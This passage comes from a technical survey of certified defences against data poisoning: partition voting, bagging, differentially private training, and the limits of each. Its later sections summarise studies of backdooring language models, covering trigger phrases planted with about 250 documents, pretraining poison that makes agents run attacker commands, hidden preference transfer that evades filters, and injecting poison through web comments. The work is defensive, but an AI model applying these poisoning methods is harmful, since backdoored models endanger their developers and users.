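1. The correct rule labels a round cap positive, including its edge, and the rest of the globe negative. All training and test inputs lie on the edge, so all of them are positive.
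2. To attack one test input, the attacker draws a second circle of the same size that touches the first only at that input. The attacker adds points from the second circle, which are truly negative.
3. A different rule now fits the data equally well. It labels the cap inside the second circle negative, including its edge, and everything else positive.

The two rules give different answers for the test input, and nothing in the data shows which is correct, so any learner is wrong half the time on average. The attacker needs to insert only as many points as there are training examples.

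The construction depends on inputs that lie exactly on the boundary. If every test input is at least a minimum distance from the boundary, called a margin, a learner can divide the space into small cells and give each cell the label of a training example in it. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and Blum and colleagues prove that exponential growth is unavoidable. With a margin of 1/8 in a space of radius about 1, their bound is about 14 billion examples for an attackable rate of 1% in 3,072 dimensions, the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image. The bound is for a worst-case distribution, and real images may be much easier. In two dimensions, a learner that finds the direction of the boundary by binary search needs far fewer examples.

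Limiting the number of insertions makes the problem manageable. To defend against up to r insertions, Blum and colleagues split the data at random into 10r + 1 blocks, train a model on each and take a majority vote. For the vote to be wrong, at least 5r + 1 models must be wrong. The insertions can affect at most r models, so at least 4r + 1 would have been wrong without the attack. If each model errs on 1% of inputs, that many models can be wrong together on at most 2.5% of inputs.

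For an attackable rate of a, the voting method needs on the order of V · r/a training examples, times a logarithmic factor. With V = 10, r = 100 and a = 1%, V · r/a is 100,000. For some classes, every learner needs at least on the order of V · r/a examples, even when all the insertions are true. The voting method also works against false insertions, so in the worst case over classes, knowing that the attacker adds only true examples reduces the number needed by at most a logarithmic factor and a constant.

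An attacker who must choose the insertions before the test input is drawn can do much less damage, because the standard bound on average error still holds for learners that fit their data perfectly. But Larsen and colleagues proved that a constant number of correctly labelled insertions can increase the error of several of the best voting learners by a logarithmic factor. Johny reports that Mehrotra has since shown that no learner can avoid this factor for some classes.

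A learner can also be allowed to say "I don't know". *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) studies a learner that labels inputs one at a time while an attacker inserts correctly labeled examples. In the worst case, the total number of mistakes and unnecessary abstentions over T rounds must grow at least in proportion to √T.

### A learner that true examples cannot harm

Suppose the correct positive region is an interval from A to B, and the learner labels as positive only the shortest interval that contains all the positive training examples. If there are none, it labels everything negative. The proof that truthful insertions cannot harm it takes three steps:

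1. Every true positive example lies between A and B, so the learner's interval does too. Its only mistakes are positives that it misses.
2. A true positive insertion can widen the learner's interval but never shrink it, and a true negative insertion leaves it unchanged.
3. A positive input that the learner labels correctly therefore stays inside its interval, and a negative input stays outside. No correct prediction can change.

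The attackable rate of this learner equals its error rate. The same argument works for any class of rules in which the overlap of two positive regions is also in the class, such as axis-aligned rectangles. The learner, known as Closure, predicts positive only on the smallest region in the class that contains all the positive examples. Its expected error after training on n clean examples is at most (21V + 34)/n, and inserting correctly labeled points cannot raise this error. For intervals and 10,000 clean examples, the expected error is at most 0.76%.

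V alone does not determine whether such protection is available. Johny compares two classes with V = 2. In one, Closure's error stays on the order of 1/n under any number of truthful insertions, while in the other every learner loses a logarithmic factor. Nobody has yet found a property of a class that determines which case applies.

### Certificates against truthful attackers only

A certificate restricted to truthful insertions can be much larger than a general one, but to issue it the defender has to rule out harmful true examples without knowing the correct rule. The defender can sometimes do this for the shortest-interval learner. Suppose the defender knows only that the correct positive region is an interval and that the original training data are correct, with positives at 0.40 and 0.60 and a negative at 0.70. No true positive can lie at 0.8 or above, because the positive interval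 would then include 0.70. The negative prediction for the test input 0.8 therefore has an unlimited radius against truthful insertions, although its general radius is 0.

The defender can't guarantee that the prediction for an input at 0.65 will stay the same. The correct interval might extend to 0.68, and inserting a correctly labeled positive point there would change the prediction from negative to positive. That change would correct a mistake, but it would still violate a certificate that the label stays the same.

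This reasoning applies to any learner that always picks, from a known class, a rule that fits its data. If all the rules that fit the current data agree on a test input, truthful insertions cannot change the prediction, because they can only rule out some of those rules. Even with the factory's cut-off rule, no number of truthful insertions can change the prediction for a part at 9 or above, or at 2 or below. A false record can, since one sound part falsely recorded at 10 would move the cut-off to 9.5 and change the prediction for a part at 9.4. The rules disagree on parts between 2 and 9, so those parts get no such certificate.

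*Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) extends this idea to false examples. Its learner takes every rule in the class that makes at most a given number of errors on the poisoned data, and certifies a label as correct if all of these rules predict it. No other learner with this kind of guarantee can certify an input that this one cannot.

DPA could also tolerate more insertions if they are truthful and its base models are shortest-interval models. A true insertion can then correct a wrong vote but never make a correct vote wrong, so with two classes no number of truthful insertions can overturn a correct majority. If the base model is the factory's cut-off rule, one true example can still flip a vote, and DPA's usual count of one lost vote per insertion may be accurate.

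There is currently no comparable shortcut for neural networks. A large network can fit the same training images in so many ways that the possible fits disagree about almost every new image, so a certificate based on agreement would cover almost none of them. Johny's proofs also do not show that ordinary network training is insertion-stable. A defender who uses neural networks therefore has to rely on the general certificate, even if every inserted example is known to be true.

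## Accuracy, computation and certified budgets compared with real attacks

A general certificate is useful if it covers as many examples as real attackers insert and the defended model is still accurate enough to use. An ordinary network trained on all the data correctly classifies over 99% of MNIST digits, about 99% of traffic signs and about 95% of CIFAR-10 photographs. These are typical results and don't come from the same experiments as the figures for the defended models. The last column shows how many examples all the models together process in one pass over their data, as a multiple of the training set's size.

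| Method and data | Undefended accuracy | Defended clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | r as a share of the data | Models trained, all run for each prediction | Training work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA, MNIST, S = 1,200 | over 99% | 95.85% | 50% at r = 448 | 0.75% | 1,200 | 1 |
| Bagging, MNIST, b = 100 | over 99% | at least 91.1% | 91.1% at r = 100 | 0.17% | 1,000 | 1.7 |
| DPA, traffic signs, S = 50 | about 99% | 89.20% | 50% at r = 20 | 0.05% | 50 | 1 |
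| DPA, CIFAR-10, S = 50 | about 95% | 70.16% | 50% at r = 9 | 0.02% | 50 | 1 |
| Finite Aggregation, CIFAR-10, S = 50, d = 32 | about 95% | 70.44% | 50.31% at r = 10 | 0.02% | 1,600 | 32 |
| DP-SGD, Fashion-MNIST, σ = 3 | over 90% | at least 52% | 52% at r of about 73 | 0.12% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| DPA, language-model tool calls, S = 500 | unknown | 67% | at least 17% at r = 248 | 0.5% | 500 | 1 |

For bagging and DP-SGD, the table uses certified accuracy as a lower bound on clean accuracy, because a certified correct prediction is also correct without an attack. The DP-SGD radius includes the correction for the mistaken group bound.

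On handwritten digits, DPA lowers accuracy by about four percentage points and certifies predictions against hundreds of insertions. On CIFAR-10, it raises the error rate from about 5% to 30% and certifies half the test images against only nine insertions.

DPA adds little compute to training, since its models together process each example once per pass. Prediction takes more because every model has to run, which is manageable for a thousand small digit classifiers but demanding for 500 language models. DP-SGD also takes a lot of compute to train, because each of the 1,000 models trains on the full dataset. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* describes certification as an offline step that can run in parallel. That helps with a fixed test set, but a new input still needs votes from all the stored models.

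Private training also makes each model less accurate. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) reports a best accuracy of 56.4% for DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 without outside data. Under the Gaussian approximation, this much noise certifies about four insertions if the models split 90% to 10%, and about seven if 1,000 models are unanimous. A vote of many private models would probably be more accurate than one, but DPA with 50 shards has 70% accuracy before any insertions. The paper's own method reaches 82.96% at the same ε, but it protects only the images, not their labels. An inserted example includes a label, so this ε does not limit its effect.

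### How many examples attackers need

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many documents it takes to poison a language model during pretraining. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, inserting 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

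Fine-tuning gave a similar result. When Souly and colleagues increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the attack's success still depended mainly on how many examples were poisoned.

Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether it survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more harmful behaviour, in which an agent runs a command of the attacker's choosing. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token pretraining set, or about 500,000 documents, and kept all later training clean. Their largest model, with four billion parameters, ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the prompts containing the trigger. With a different trigger, the figure was 10.5%. In a single run with that weaker trigger and 2,500 poisoned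 documents, the attack still succeeded on 1.4% of prompts.

The number of documents needed therefore depends heavily on the behaviour and the trigger. Success also rose with model size in every configuration Hu and colleagues tested, so fewer documents may be enough to produce the same effect in larger models.

The attacker also has to get the documents into the training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a comment posted on a random web page would end up in training data. About 3.4% of pages have comments, 71.9% of simulated comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the quality filters. The product of these rates is about 0.13%, so an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible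 with automated posting.

Voting gives little protection if there are too few shards. Yang, Wang and colleagues (*Weaponizing Ground Truth*, 2026) inserted 5 to 100 files for each of 60 programs that they wanted malware detectors to misclassify. One hundred files were 0.06% of the training data. The files' labels were false, although they came from real antivirus software.

| Source of the labels | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, DPA with 5 shards |
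|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Defender | 97.92% | 88.88% |
| 13 antivirus programs | 92.08% | 86.38% |

These results do not test DPA's guarantee, because DPA with five shards can certify robustness to at most two insertions, and the attack used 100 files per target. Each shard received about 20 of those files on average. Yang and colleagues found that 25 files were enough for success rates of 90.63% and 82.08% against undefended detectors, so the vote's small benefit is unsurprising.

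Certifying against 100 insertions would take at least 200 shards of about 840 files each. The certificate must also cover insertions aimed at other targets. If the attacker targets all 60 programs at once, the certificate must cover 6,000 insertions, which takes at least 12,000 shards of about 14 files each.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a much larger scale. The researchers fine-tuned models on up to 52,000 short answers written by a model that had been told to love a particular person, country or religion. Although they had removed every visible reference to the subject from the answers, the fine-tuned models still picked up the preference. Many of the answers are correct, such as one that converts 15 °C to 59 °F, so the attack comes close to truthful insertion.

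Most of the experiments used entirely poisoned datasets. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean examples, the attack's success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number. It worked as well with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples as with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean ones.

The attack survived 11 defences that work on the data, including a control that deleted 10% of the examples at random. Filters based on word frequencies or a language model's classifications caught at most 6% of the poisoned examples, even when the model was told exactly how the attack worked. Rewriting every answer with another model weakened most of the attacks but did not stop them. A classifier trained on samples of the same poison stopped one attack in four.

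Splitting the data doesn't help against this attack either. If 40% of the examples are poisoned, about 40% of each shard will be too. More shards do weaken an attack that depends on the number of poisoned examples, because each model is trained on fewer of them.

### What certifying 250 insertions requires

Under DPA, 250 insertions can remove a lead of 500 votes, so the defender needs at least 500 shards. With exactly 500, the models have to be unanimous. The table shows the requirements for three possible vote splits, with two classes and 50,000 training examples. The last row uses the CIFAR-10 settings from the section on DP-SGD, with eight passes and an average batch of 128.

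| Method | 99% to 1% | 90% to 10% | 70% to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPA: shards (examples in each) | 511 (98) | 625 (80) | 1,250 (40) |
| Bagging: largest subsample b | 136 | 117 | 67 |
| Group privacy with δ = 0: largest ε | 0.016 | 0.0064 | 0.0020 |
| DP-SGD, Gaussian approximation: smallest σ | about 15 | about 28 | about 68 |

On MNIST, DPA does better than this for half of the test images, and the tool-calling experiment fell only two insertions short. On CIFAR-10 without pretrained features, models trained on 200 images each were right only 35% of the time, so the votes of models trained on 80 images each would hardly ever split 90% to 10%. At that split, DP-SGD needs more than nine times the noise used in the published experiments. A defender could instead keep σ at 3 and collect about 4.3 million images, if the votes, batch size and number of passes stay the same.

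More data helps DPA even more. The largest models in Souly and colleagues' study trained on 260 billion tokens. Splitting these into 500 shards leaves 520 million tokens for each model. At the study's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a 26-million-parameter model, which is far too small to be a useful assistant. A set of 13 trillion tokens would leave 26 billion per shard, enough for 1.3 billion parameters. If attackers need only a constant number of documents, larger training sets make it easier to certify against that number. But the defender would have to run 500 models to generate each token, and the votes would have to stay nearly unanimous.

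### Pretraining with differential privacy

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes an open language model with one billion parameters that Google pretrained entirely with DP-SGD. Its privacy guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the protected unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens.

Suppose that 1% of clean training runs would produce a model with some harmful behaviour. By the simple group-privacy bound, the probability is at most 7.4% after one poisoned sequence and at most 55% after two. After three, the bound is above 100%. If only one clean run in a million produced the behaviour, the bound would be 16% after six sequences and above 100% after seven. From 13 sequences on, the δ term alone is greater than 1, so the bound gives no limit, however rare the behaviour is in clean runs.

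One document can appear in several sequences, because VaultGemma's data preparation can split a document across sequences and include it up to seven times, though most sources contribute each document fewer than three times. The poisoned documents in the gibberish attack averaged 1,680 tokens. A document of that length spans at least two sequences, and seven copies span at least 14, so a single document could be enough to make the bound vacuous. All 250 poisoned documents would take up at least 411 sequences, even without repeats.

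A full privacy profile would give a better bound. A rough estimate from the published batch size and noise suggests that the bound would cover a few dozen inserted sequences when the vote is 90% to 10%. Taking that vote would require many separate pretraining runs, and one run of VaultGemma used 2,048 chips.

Differentially private training also lowers accuracy a lot. VaultGemma scores 11% on TriviaQA, compared with 40% for Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of the same size. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, VaultGemma scores 39% and Gemma 3 1B scores 61%. Sinha and colleagues estimate that private training is about five years behind ordinary training.

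### Assumptions that can fail in practice

A defender usually chooses the number of shards, the learning rate and other settings by measuring accuracy on a validation set. If the validation examples come from the same public source as the training data, an attacker can poison them too. A few insertions could then change the chosen settings and therefore every base model, which the certificate does not account for.

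The simplest remedy is to fix the settings in advance or choose them on trusted data. A defender without trusted data can fix a list of settings, train a full set of models for each, and certify a prediction only if every set of models gives the same label with a radius of at least r. The label then stays the same whichever setting the attacker makes the defender choose, but the computation needed for training grows with the length of the list.

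Developers of language models usually also remove near-copies from web text. Like any other filtering, this has to happen within each shard, which leaves more duplicates.

The assumption of a trusted pretrained model is harder to avoid. Hu and colleagues showed that the effects of poisoned pretraining data can persist through later training on clean data, so a clean fine-tuning set does not make the shared model safe.

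Good pretrained features are also unavailable for some tasks. Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* that ImageNet and CIFAR-10 mostly show everyday objects, while public collections contain few images like chest X-rays or retinal scans. Certified results that rely on ImageNet features may therefore overstate what a hospital could achieve.

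Mokhtari and colleagues also recommend comparing private methods with a pretrained model that has seen none of the task's training data, which corresponds to ε = 0. This comparison is also useful for certified defences, because inserting points into the task's training data cannot change such a model.

A certificate with a small insertion budget also offers little protection if one person can add thousands of records. To limit this, the defender can hash each record's source, such as the user account or website, instead of its content. All the records from one source then fall into the same shard, and r counts malicious sources. An attacker can get around this by opening many accounts or, as in Graf and colleagues' scenario, by posting comments on many other people's websites.

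Comments can also be harder to certify against, because they alter pages that may already be in the training set. If the defender assigns pages to shards by hashing their text, an altered page can move from one shard to another, so it counts as two changes. Certifying against 250 altered pages then takes at least 1,000 shards. Hashing the web address instead keeps the old and new versions in the same shard, so 500 shards are again enough.

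### Measured protection

Defenders can reply that a certificate assumes the worst attack, and that real attacks are usually much weaker. DPA's proof assumes that a single inserted example can make a model predict any class the attacker wants. Souly and colleagues found that even 100 documents were not enough to poison one language model. If each of 500 shard models needed about 250 documents, an attacker would have to insert roughly 62,500 documents to change half of a unanimous vote, which is 250 times the certified number. This is only an estimate, since models trained on small shards may be easier to poison and a better attack may need fewer documents.

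Some experiments support the reply. The private decision trees of Vos and colleagues and the voting language models of Ghitu and Wicker both resisted real attacks much better than they were guaranteed to. Graf and colleagues found that clean instruction tuning removed much of the bias they had planted during pretraining. About 40% remained in a model with 65 million parameters and less than 15% in one with 709 million. Hu and colleagues saw the opposite trend with size, so a developer can't assume that larger models will be less affected.

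Measured protection applies only to the attacks that somebody has tried, whereas a certificate still holds when someone invents a better attack. The filters that failed against *Phantom Transfer* had worked well against older attacks. One of them, based on word frequencies, had caught every example of a standard backdoor that relied on an unusual word.

Part of the gap between proofs and attacks comes from the proofs. Abstract Gradient Training, for example, tracks a range for every parameter of a single network. In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) keep the calculation fast by picking the most damaging examples separately for each parameter, although no real set of insertions is likely to be the worst for all of them at once.

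*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by treating the entire training run as one optimisation problem. The solution is the strongest possible attack, so it shows exactly how much poisoning the model can tolerate. So far the method works only for small linear models with fixed starting weights. It also assumes that each poisoned example replaces a clean one in the same batch, so it doesn't cover insertions.
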